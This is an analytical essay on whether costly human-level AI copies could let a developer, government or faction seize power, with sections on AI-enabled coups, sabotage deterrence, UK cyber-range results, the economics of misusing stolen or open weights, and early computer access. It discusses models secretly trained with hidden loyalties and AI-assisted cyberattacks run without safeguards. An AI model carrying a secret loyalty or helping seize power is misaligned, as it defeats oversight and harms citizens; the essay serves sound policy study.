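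Copies also pass on knowledge more easily than people do. If one finds a technique that works, it can write the method down and all the others can read it within minutes. An agency would need years to train 1,700 recruits, and some would leave. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra copies may add little, as in METR's NanoGPT test.

Using AI copies instead of people could also reduce the risk of leaks from disaffected staff. The Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people, and Soviet spies got inside it. However, a fleet of copies would have a large physical footprint, since 1,700 of these copies would occupy about 340,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and draw several hundred megawatts. KatjaGrace reports Bostrom's view that large projects are easy to monitor and that small ones designed to be secret are hard to trace. An expensive fleet falls between the two,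 because foreign governments could see the data centre by satellite but not whether the copies were designing drugs or planning a war.

### Coups without collaborators

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

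*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at work such as planning, cyberattacks and weapons design, and names three ways they could help a small group seize power. The AI might be openly loyal to the head of an institution, so that a president or chief executive could have it do what staff would refuse to do. Someone might secretly train it to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. Or one group might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anything available to those who could resist the group.

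High running costs make the exclusive-access route more likely, because hardly anyone else would have the system. They also limit how many people the group could replace. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989. A fleet of 1,700 copies would replace about 8% of them at human speed and about 78% at ten times human speed. The fleet could handle the planning for a coup much more easily than it could read the messages of 50 million citizens or guard every television station.

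Cheaper models could do some of that mass work, such as sorting messages or steering drones, while the costly copies make the plans. Until governments have automated much of their armed forces, a coup would still need many soldiers and police, but perhaps not the lawyers, analysts and officers who now have to draw up the orders and might leak them.

### What copies can't hurry

Much of the work of gaining power happens outside a computer. Suppose a project would take T years in total, that thinking takes up a fraction f of that time, and that AI speeds up the thinking by a factor of k. The project then takes

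T × [(1 − f) + f/k]

If a weapons programme would normally take ten years, 40% of it design and analysis, AI copies working around the clock at ten times human speed would do that part 42 times faster and cut the total to 6.1 years. Infinitely fast copies would cut it to six. The remaining work might take less time if better designs needed fewer tests or the AIs' owner used existing factories, but rivals would still have years to notice and catch up.

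Nuclear weapons make it very hard for one actor to dominate the others. If a rival has 1,500 usable warheads and a surprise attack disables 99% of them, the remaining 15 are enough to destroy the attacker's largest cities. Some of the 1,500 will be on submarines that nobody has located. An AI could help to find submarines or confuse a command system, but its owner would have to risk the country on a plan that no one could rehearse. A human leader with costly AI copies probably would not do that, though one reader in the discussion under KatjaGrace's summary suggested that a machine with no aversion to risk might.

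The rest of the world is also much larger than any one project. In a guest section of the same summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Most new technologies spread before that happens, because their owners gain more by selling them widely than by keeping them. A reader objected that such a team wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could beat the world's armies or steal from everyone else. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal theirs.

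Christiano's calculation looks less reassuring now. Multiplying $1 billion by 10,000 gives $10 trillion, but OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion and would need to grow only 200-fold to reach that figure. That is still an enormous increase for a system that costs more to run than a person earns.

Rivals are also close behind. After the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, RUSI, a British defence think tank, wrote that the model should not be treated as an isolated breakthrough. OpenAI had already introduced a security model, and China's 360 Digital Security Group had claimed significant progress on a system that finds software vulnerabilities. Once several actors have an equally good model, those with more chips can do more with it. By the earlier estimates, China's chips could run about 4,000 of these copies, over twice the developer's 1,700. So the developer's power would depend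 on nobody else having an equally good model, which it could probably count on for a year or so at most.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that can't catch up might try to break the leader's machines instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

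Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state is about to build AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might fail to control, the others face a threat to their survival and will try to stop it. They can spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack the power or cooling of its data centres over the internet and, if all that fails, bomb the data centres. The threat of attack is credible because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. Each state knows this and therefore holds back from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in this position, and recommend making it more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and allowing some form of inspection.

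The analogy with nuclear deterrence has drawn the most criticism. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, analysts at the research organisation RAND, questioned it in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for a visible attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the feared event, based on a guess about what a rival is about to achieve. A state that misjudges the timing either starts a conflict over nothing or acts too late for its threat to work.

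Arnold makes the same point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and measure electricity use, but a jump in capability may come from a better algorithm that leaves no outward trace.

High running costs make sabotage harder in one way and easier in another. Developers can spread inference over many sites, so an attacker would have to find and damage more of them. But the attacker could erase a narrow lead by destroying a small share of the leader's chips. If the leader has 1,700 copies and its rival has 1,500 of equal quality, losing an eighth of its chips would leave the leader with about 1,490, slightly fewer than its rival. If capability came mostly from pre-training, the same damage would matter less, because each copy would need little compute and the remaining chips could still run plenty of them.

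An expensive fleet may also give more warning. A developer that moved half its chips from customers to a secret military project would have to cut usage limits, raise prices or cancel contracts, and millions of people would notice. But an ordinary chip shortage looks the same from outside, so a nervous rival could easily mistake a commercial decision for war preparations.

I doubt that deterrence of this kind could be stable, though the threat seems real enough to make any government hesitate before relying on a few data centres.

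### What the British cyber tests add

Both arguments are easiest to test with cyberattacks, because these need no factories and hardly any waiting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures models' ability to carry out such attacks using *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to take over without human help.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. AISI estimates that this 32-step attack on a small company network would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from May, including the first success on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones,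 and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

| Month | Range | Model | Runs solved | Tokens per run | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million | – |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | up to 100 million | – |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million | – |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million | – |
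| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | – | $429 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 73.1 million (median) | $168 |

The costs are from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the December run counts are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault.

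These attacks were cheap. At $15,000 an hour, $168 buys about 40 seconds of a 10,000-stream copy. Earlier models were cheap to run too. Bowley's sceptical blog post, *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's best run on The Last Ones cost about $80 and took ten hours. It completed 22 of the 32 steps, which he equates to about six hours of human work, or around $13 per hour of human work. Bowley objects that it was slower than a person. GPT-6.2 Astra still took a median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, although The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* mentions a solution in just over five hours.

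In this field, a small budget already buys substantial capability, which is consistent with the case for a few copies. Attacking a thousand networks like Zero Energy would cost about $168,000 in tokens. But the low price also weakens the case for a lasting advantage, because it makes the capability hard for one actor to keep to itself. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's April score within weeks, and the cost of solving Zero Energy fell by more than half between two OpenAI models released about three months apart. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend. Even at the February pace, a rival six months behind could handle tasks about 40% as long as the leader's.

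Spending more improves reliability somewhat. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, going from 50% to 90% takes eight doublings, or 256 times the budget. Only a rich actor could afford that for its most important targets.

An attack meant to disarm a nuclear power would need to be extremely reliable, because a government that failed couldn't move on to another target as a thief can. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. At that rate, the chance of breaking into all 20 of 20 separate networks on the first attempt is under 1%. With a 99% success rate, the chance rises to 82%, which leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one network survives and its owner retaliates.

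### What the simulated networks leave out

The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models started with access to the network. AISI said it was therefore unable to tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Zero Energy is only partial evidence on that question. Its machines had automated protection, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. Help Net Security also reports that one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest updates, and the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details.

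Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Straits Times reports, because larger budgets, better tools or human help could improve the results.

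The largest gap in the argument for decisive power is what happens after the break-in. Taking over a company's research network does not give an attacker control of a country's missiles, some of which run on isolated and very old equipment. A victim can disconnect machines, restore backups and strike back by other means. Defenders can also run the same models on their own networks first and, unlike attackers, have permission to fix the flaws they find.

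The tests are also relevant to deterrence by sabotage. A data centre's power and cooling depend on industrial control systems, which the Cooling Tower range simulates. The three successes in ten attempts suggest that AI could help a rival damage such systems, although AISI did not simulate a frontier developer's data centre. Easier sabotage makes the threat more credible, but it also gives more actors the means to carry it out. A government whose data centre fails at a tense moment may not know who attacked it, or whether anyone did.

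### Developer, government or faction

All the models in these tests ran without their usual safeguards against cyber misuse. Ordinary customers can't switch those safeguards off, but the developer can, and perhaps so can a government it works with. What an actor can do with a model therefore depends on whether they control the safeguards as well as on the model's abilities.

| Holder | What it already has | What it still needs | Who could stop it |
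|---|---|---|---|
| Private developer | Weights, engineers, chips or leases | Armed force, territory, legal authority | Its home government, cloud owners, staff |
| Government | Armed forces, police, legal powers | The weights, or a willing developer | Rival states, courts, officials |
| Small faction inside either | Passwords, senior positions | Secrecy and obedience | Colleagues, auditors, the rest of the state |

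A **private developer** would know the system best but have the least control over anything else. Police can enter its offices, its landlord can turn off the chips, and its home government may have legal means to direct or take over some of its capacity. It could become extremely rich and influence elections or policy, which would be serious, but it could dominate only if the state didn't intervene. Secretly using its copies to break into the state's systems might delay the response, but would also give the state a strong reason to send soldiers.

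A **government** can combine a few copies with its existing army, intelligence service and nuclear arsenal, so even a modest improvement in planning or codebreaking might decide a war against a weaker country. Another nuclear power could still retaliate or resort to sabotage. A realistic outcome is that the leading government is unusually strong until its rivals obtain similar systems, and uses that time to extract concessions on trade or territory that might outlast its lead.

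A small faction has the most to gain from a few copies, because it only has to capture an institution that is already powerful, rather than defeat the world. KatjaGrace reports Bostrom's distinction between the people who work on a project and the people who control it. She remarked in the discussion that even if the United States could have dominated the world with early nuclear weapons, no small group within the project could easily have done so. The bombs needed aircrews, factories and a president's order. A human-level AI might do much of the planning and technical work that used to require hundreds of people to agree.

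Nuclear deterrence doesn't protect against a coup, since a government can't threaten its own capital with missiles. Foreign rivals may not learn of the plot in time, and some might welcome it. The main defences are inside the institution. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. These measures would have to bind the people at the top, who have the authority to make exceptions.

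High running costs would help the auditors in one way, by making diverted copies easier to notice. A faction that diverted 200 of the 1,700 copies would take about 12% of the developer's capacity, and customers or researchers who lost access would ask where it had gone. If each copy needed only one stream, the developer could run 17 million copies, and 200 would be about 0.001% of them. A log of computing jobs could expose the 12% diversion within days, unless the person behind it also controlled the log.

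## Do high running costs stop misuse of stolen or open model weights?

A developer can catch someone misusing its own chips by checking its log of computing jobs, but the log won't cover a stolen copy of the weights run elsewhere. A thief doesn't pay for training and can run the model anywhere with enough hardware. Someone still has to pay for the chips and electricity used in every hour of work.

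Ord expects high running costs to make weights less attractive to steal. He considers a future in which training compute stops growing at about GPT-5's level while models use 100 times as much inference on each task. Most of the cost of using a model at scale would then come from running it, and a thief would still have to pay that cost.

In the earlier comparison of a large and a small developer, the large developer spent $1 per task on training. Suppose it charges customers its average cost, and a thief, like the small developer, pays 25% more than it does for chips.

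| Developer's running cost per task | Developer's price | Thief's cost | Thief's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | $1.25 | $0.75 |
| $100 | $101 | $125 | –$24 |

In the second case, a thief who only wanted the model's work would do better to become a customer.

Theft is worth more when the developer's price is far above cost. If the developer charged $200 for the $100 task, the thief would save $75 each time. If it refused to sell access, the weights would be worth the value of the work minus the cost of running them. A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can't lose access later, which may matter more to a criminal than the price.

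### Attackers who need only a few answers

Ord limits his argument to use at scale. Someone who wants very good performance on a handful of tasks, such as finding information that would help them get a chemical or biological weapon, pays the high price only a handful of times. If the cost of an answer rises from $1 to $10,000, a fraudster who needs a million answers has to give up, but someone who needs five can buy them for $50,000.

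He also points out that when extra inference improves performance, a model too weak to be dangerous at its normal settings might become dangerous if someone spends enough on each answer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this to open models, which attackers can use without getting past a closed model's safeguards. They cite a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's o3-mini with a new inference technique. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

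However, extra spending can make up for a weaker model only up to a point. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every period he examined. Models trained with more compute also did better at any given token budget. On difficult science questions, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the larger models reached with about 111,000. That is 14 times as many, although he puts the exchange rate at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times.

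A model trained with a tenth of the compute costs roughly a third as much per token, so using 14 times as many tokens costs less than five times as much. But using more tokens to make up for a weaker model seems to work worst on hard problems. On a test of scientific programming, each extra token improved the larger of two OpenAI open models about five times as much as the smaller one. An attacker with a weak model may therefore be unable to complete the most ambitious tasks, however much they spend.

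### The cost of one success

Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. For a single kind of attack, the answer depends mainly on four numbers. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

c / p

An attack is worth trying, on average, if this is less than the gain from a success. An attacker with a budget of B can afford B/c attempts, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

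1 − (1 − p)^(B/c)

The table applies this to three attackers, using invented budgets, gains and probabilities. An attempt costs the fraud operation 5 cents and each of the other two attackers $2,000. In the last column, running costs are 100 times higher.

| Attacker | Budget | Gain per success | Chance per attempt | Cost per success | The same at 100 times the running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
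| Mass-fraud operation | $50,000 | $500 | 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Criminal group seeking one large success | $100,000 | $2 million | 1 in 20 | $40,000 | $4 million |
| State | $1 billion | $1 billion | 1 in 20 | $40,000 | $4 million |

At the lower cost, the fraud operation makes $450 per victim. At the higher cost, it spends $5,000 per victim to gain $500, so a larger budget would increase its losses. High running costs stop it unless the extra inference also makes its messages more convincing. If the chance of success rose to 1 in 50, each success would cost $250 and the fraud would be profitable again.

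The criminal group can initially afford 50 attempts, which give it a 92% chance of success. If running costs rise 100-fold, a single attempt costs twice the group's budget. Even a richer group would lose money, because each success would cost $4 million on average and bring in $2 million. If running costs rise only tenfold, each success costs $400,000 on average, a fifth of what it brings in. But the group can then afford only five attempts, which give it a 23% chance of success, so its budget limits it even though the attack is profitable on average.

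The state is hardly affected. Running costs would have to rise 25,000-fold before a success cost as much as it was worth.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success. They also leave out staff, equipment and the risk of prison. For many crimes, those probably matter more than the price of AI, so a rise or fall in that price would make less difference.

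### What attempts cost with today's open models

In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026), a 100-million-token run on one simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open. On smaller tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI used the model makers' advertised prices, so an attacker's costs might differ.

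A low cost per attempt doesn't guarantee a low cost per success. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the cyber skill or couldn't stay on track through a long task. If a model has no chance of finishing, the expected cost of a success, c/p, is infinite, whether a run costs $46 or $1.19.

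At least one test has measured the cost of complete successes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a later version, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. The invented criminal group could easily afford this, though the attacks lose much of their value once users have the update. Software makers can therefore reduce the attacker's gain by shipping fixes faster, which may be easier than raising the attacker's costs.

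### The hardware an open model needs

A large open model can run on a single server. Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, needs about 520 gigabytes of memory when compressed. Local AI Master, a website of guides to running models, puts the minimum at eight Nvidia H100 chips or four of the newer B200s. This seems plausible, because vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends eight H200s or four B200s for a model two-thirds the size.

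The rents below use SpaceX's late-November asking price of $10 to $12 an hour for each Blackwell chip in a small cluster.

| Model | Parameters | Blackwell chips | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 4 | $40–48 |
| Kimi K3, minimum | 2.8 trillion | 8 | $80–96 |
| Kimi K3, for many users | 2.8 trillion | 64 or more | $640–768 or more |

The minimum for Kimi K3 comes from *Kimi K3*, a guide by the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running open models. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that the model's developer recommends at least 64 chips for a service with many users, but an attacker who wants only a few answers doesn't need such a service.

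Older chips can be cheaper to rent. Thunder Compute advertises hardware for Kimi K2.6 from $1.09 an hour. If that is the price of one chip, eight would cost under $9 an hour. Even at SpaceX's rates, the four-chip server costs less than METR's figure of $120 an hour for an engineer.

Speed is not much of an obstacle either. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 chips, and 370 when a small helper model drafts text for the large one to check.

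By contrast, one copy of a human-level system that needs heavy inference would take about 200 Blackwell chips to run 10,000 parallel streams, according to the earlier estimate. Together, those chips rent for $2,000 to $2,400 an hour. An attacker with improvised software would probably use them less efficiently and pay more.

Attackers who aren't in a hurry can use fewer chips and wait. If some of the work can run in sequence, four chips could do an hour of that copy's work in about 50 hours, at the same total cost. Waiting helps someone who needs a few answers by next month, but not a fraud operation that has to reply to thousands of people today.

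### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between the best closed and open models is now several months.

| Test | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | Best available | 4 months on average |
| CAISI's general tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
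| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The first figure is Epoch AI's estimate from May, and the second comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its newer range suggests the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of that newer range, which casts some doubt on the trend.

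The general figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't train for. It suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to seven or eight. However, the private tests may be unfair to open models, according to the same analysis, because testers often run the models through outside companies that serve them badly.

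A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's test of building attacks from known flaws, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Claude Mythos Preview earned 57%. In a joint preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the larger Kimi K3 was also significantly weaker than the newest closed models at cyber tasks. AISI cautions that the past lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps closed models made in April 2026.

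Similar ability takes longer to reach a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that can run on one top gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single card with 32 gigabytes of memory would be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, a forecast he calls conservative. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, so his forecast implies a total lag of about two years.

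If the lag for large open models held, an open model might match the first human-level system within a year. For much of the time that such systems remain expensive to run, that cost might then be a bigger obstacle to misuse than getting the weights.

### How quickly falling prices wear the barrier down

At 100 times the original running cost, the fraud operation needs a tenfold fall in price to break even. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall between fivefold and tenfold a year. At those rates, the operation would break even in a year to about 17 months. The criminal group needs a 28-fold fall to afford the 14 attempts that give it an even chance of success, which would take between about 17 months and two years.

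The barrier could disappear sooner. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on one broad index of tests fell by a median of 73-fold a year. At that pace, the fraud operation would wait about six months and the criminal group about nine. Depending on the method, his estimate ranges from 27-fold when he leaves out one extreme case to about 32,000-fold when he includes it, so it is mainly evidence that a rapid fall is possible.

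These rates are for a fixed level of ability, and attackers benefit fully only if they can switch to newer, more efficient models. The cost of running a particular set of weights falls much more slowly. If the only savings came from cheaper hardware, which Gundlach and colleagues put at a factor of about 1.4 a year, a 100-fold fall would take almost 14 years. Better software for running models would shorten that. A skilled thief might also distil the stolen model into one that is cheaper to run.

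Attackers therefore get most of the fast decline in costs from new open releases. The cost barrier would last much longer if every developer stopped releasing stronger or more efficient open weights, but one developer stopping alone would have little effect.

### Stolen accounts and cloud credit

An attacker can also make someone else pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal pays $200 for access to a hijacked cloud account and uses $10,000 of computing before the owner notices. The criminal has paid 2 cents per dollar of computing. At that rate, if running costs rose 100-fold, work that once cost a legitimate customer $1 would cost the criminal $2.

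The supply of such accounts limits what this can achieve. At the higher running cost, the fraud operation uses $5,000 of computing per victim, so one account's $10,000 covers two victims. The criminal group uses $200,000 per attempt, so it would need 20 accounts each time. A copy running on 200 chips would use up $10,000 in four or five hours, and the account's owner might get an alert well before then.

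Stolen accounts therefore help most with small jobs that finish before anyone looks at the bill. A stolen cloud account lets a criminal run an open or stolen model without the safeguards and monitoring that come with a frontier developer's account. Cloud companies can reduce the problem by capping spending on new or unusual activity, though this somewhat inconveniences honest customers whose work suddenly grows.

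### Is it still worth guarding the weights?

Slides based on the work of Gundlach and colleagues describe cybersecurity as crucial if only big models have advanced capabilities. Ord's argument somewhat weakens this case for cybersecurity, but mainly when thieves would have to rent chips. A rival state may already have the chips. China, for example, has enough to run thousands of the 10,000-stream copies, so it might lack only the weights. Stealing them would give it an advantage over everyone else until an open model caught up.

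Developers of systems that are expensive to run therefore still have good reason to guard against foreign intelligence services and anyone who wants only a few dangerous answers. High running costs offer more protection against ordinary commercial theft.

### Open release and its timing

A developer can withdraw a closed model or improve its safeguards, but it can't recall open weights. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to build attacks when the task didn't state a harmful purpose. CAISI adds that people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

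A high running cost on release day is thus weak evidence that a release is safe. If a single successful use of a model could cause serious harm, the developer has to consider rich attackers immediately and poorer ones as costs fall. A model that would help mainly with mass fraud is a better candidate for release, because high running costs limit the fraud at first and give victims, banks and police time to adapt.

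Open weights also help defenders, who can run them privately and adapt them without sending sensitive data to a developer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a criminal group can.

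I find Papadatos more convincing about hospitals and Delangue more convincing about companies with their own security engineers. The months before an open model catches up are most useful to defenders who have access to the best closed models and the staff to act on what they find.

### Which customers cloud companies can screen

Cloud companies could verify customers' identities before renting them chips, as banks do before opening accounts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains why this is easier for training than for inference. Training usually involves large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them automated. Checking individual requests also intrudes much more on customers' privacy.

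High running costs make it easier for providers to screen customers. Running one 200-chip copy for a month would cost around $1.6 million, so a provider would have reason and opportunity to ask who the customer was, whereas a request for four chips looks like thousands of others. But an attacker could divide a large job between several providers, which would then have to share information to notice it.

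Screening can't reach people who run models on their own machines. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that free tools already let people run compressed open models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them. He warns that strict limits without a supervised alternative may push users towards foreign or informal providers and reduce what authorities know. Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing inference and judged none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

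## Who could use early computers and supercomputers, and how did access widen?

At the end of 1945 the United States had one general-purpose electronic computer, and the Army owned it. Companies, universities and households gained access over the next few decades, mostly well after weapons designers did. People can now use free tools to run open AI models on their own hardware.

### ENIAC and the hydrogen bomb

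The Army wanted a computer to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. Each table required many trajectories, and a person with a desk calculator could take up to 40 hours on a single trajectory, according to the American Physical Society. The University of Pennsylvania's Moore School had a mechanical computer that took about 30 minutes, but the Army's work kept it constantly busy. The school's engineers then built ENIAC with Army money. The Nuclear Museum reports that ENIAC cut an artillery calculation from 12 hours by hand to 30 seconds.

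ENIAC wasn't ready until after the war ended. Its first job, on 10 December 1945, was a problem from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. APS's *December 1945* says the program is still classified but probably concerned how to ignite a hydrogen bomb. Physics Today's *From Mars to Minerva* links it to the "Super", Edward Teller's design for such a bomb. The Army decided which jobs ran first, and it put a weapons project ahead of the firing tables it had paid for. The public didn't learn that the machine existed until February 1946.

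Few people knew how to use ENIAC. Lewis, in a history for Los Alamos, describes how programmers had to rewire the machine and set thousands of switches for each new problem. A scientist who got time on it therefore also needed help from people who could set it up.

### UNIVAC I and the IBM 701

The first computers that companies sold also went largely to the government and its suppliers. Remington Rand was losing money on its early UNIVAC I orders, so it persuaded two private customers, the insurer Prudential and the market research firm Nielsen, to cancel theirs. George Gray recounts this in a history that Thelen reproduces in *UNIVAC I*. The Census Bureau accepted the first machine in March 1951 and ran it at the factory for nearly a year. The bureau bought two, according to the Computer History Museum, and used them for a business census instead of the full population count. Remington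 Rand eventually built 46.

Columbia University's *The IBM 701 Defense Calculator* says that IBM made 19 of these computers and rented them for about $16,000 a month, mostly to national laboratories, the Weather Bureau, aircraft manufacturers and large companies such as General Electric. IBM had first announced a rent of $8,000, and customers kept their orders when it doubled, so the computer was evidently worth far more to them than the original price.

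Access widened mainly through the IBM 650, a cheaper, slower machine than the 701. It reached customers in 1954, two years after the 701, and rented for less than $4,000 a month. The Computer History Museum reports that IBM expected to sell 50 but made nearly 2,000, about a hundred times as many as the 701. IBM sold only 123 of the 704, a more powerful successor to the 701.

Even customers with a computer on the premises didn't have unlimited use of it. According to Strickland's *IBM Rental Practice*, the rent for a later model, the 1401, covered one shift, or 176 hours a month, and a meter recorded the hours. At the lowest rent of $2,500 a month, an hour cost about $14.

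### Why it paid to share a large computer

In 1953 Herbert Grosch, who had worked at IBM's laboratory at Columbia University, compared the cost of multiplying by hand and by machine. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes his figures. A multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents. A large computer cost $400 an hour and did a million multiplications per hour, or 25 for a cent. By Grosch's figures, the cost ratio of machine to hand multiplication was therefore about 0.01, but hardly anyone could afford the computer.

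Grosch also proposed what he "modestly" called Grosch's law. To make a calculation ten times cheaper, he wrote, you need a computer that is a hundred times faster. If a computer costs C and has speed P, the law says

P = kC²

where k is a constant that depends on the technology of the time. The cost of a calculation is proportional to C/P, or 1/(kC), so a computer that costs twice as much does each calculation for half the price.

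Suppose ten firms each rent a computer with a speed of 1 for $1,000 a month. If they pool their $10,000, they can rent one large computer with a speed of 100. Each firm can then use it a tenth of the time and get ten times as much work done for the same money.

The Shape of Code reports that data on computers from 1953 to 1961 fit Grosch's law closely. By the 1980s the law had broken down. *Grosch's law re-revisited* finds that it held among computers of similar size but not between small and large ones. *Economies of scale in computing* finds no economies of scale at all. By then a small computer gave as much calculation per dollar as a large one, so the main remaining reason to share a large computer was to run problems too big for a small one.

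AI has a milder version of this effect, because the saving from serving many people on one rack of chips soon runs out.

### Service bureaus and time-sharing

Businesses called service bureaus bought or rented large computers and sold time on them, so a small firm could pay for an hour of computing instead of a month. By 1966 about 800 bureaus were earning a total of $650 million a year, and their revenue was growing by 40% annually, according to History of Computer Communications.

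Time-sharing widened access by letting many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. In the mid-1960s, Time magazine reported that General Electric already had 88 time-sharing customers. Another company was preparing to serve Boston distributors of liquor, books and car parts, who could never have justified buying their own computer.

One of the first such systems was the Compatible Time-Sharing System, which MIT demonstrated in 1961. It gave each small program a short turn. A program that didn't finish moved to a lower queue, where its next turn was twice as long but came only when the higher queues were empty. Suppose the first turn lasts half a second. A student's calculation that needs 0.4 seconds finishes in its first turn. A professor's calculation that needs 3.5 seconds runs for half a second, then one second, then two, and may have to wait between turns while newer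 programs run.

This rule favoured short jobs, whoever sent them. It kept most users from waiting long, and nobody had to judge whose work mattered more. But MIT still decided who could have an account.

Many time-sharing users disliked depending on someone else's machine and stopped when they could. Grosch called minicomputers "the methadone" for people hooked on "the heroin of time-sharing", according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert Reuben John Grosch*.

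### Who had supercomputers in 1982

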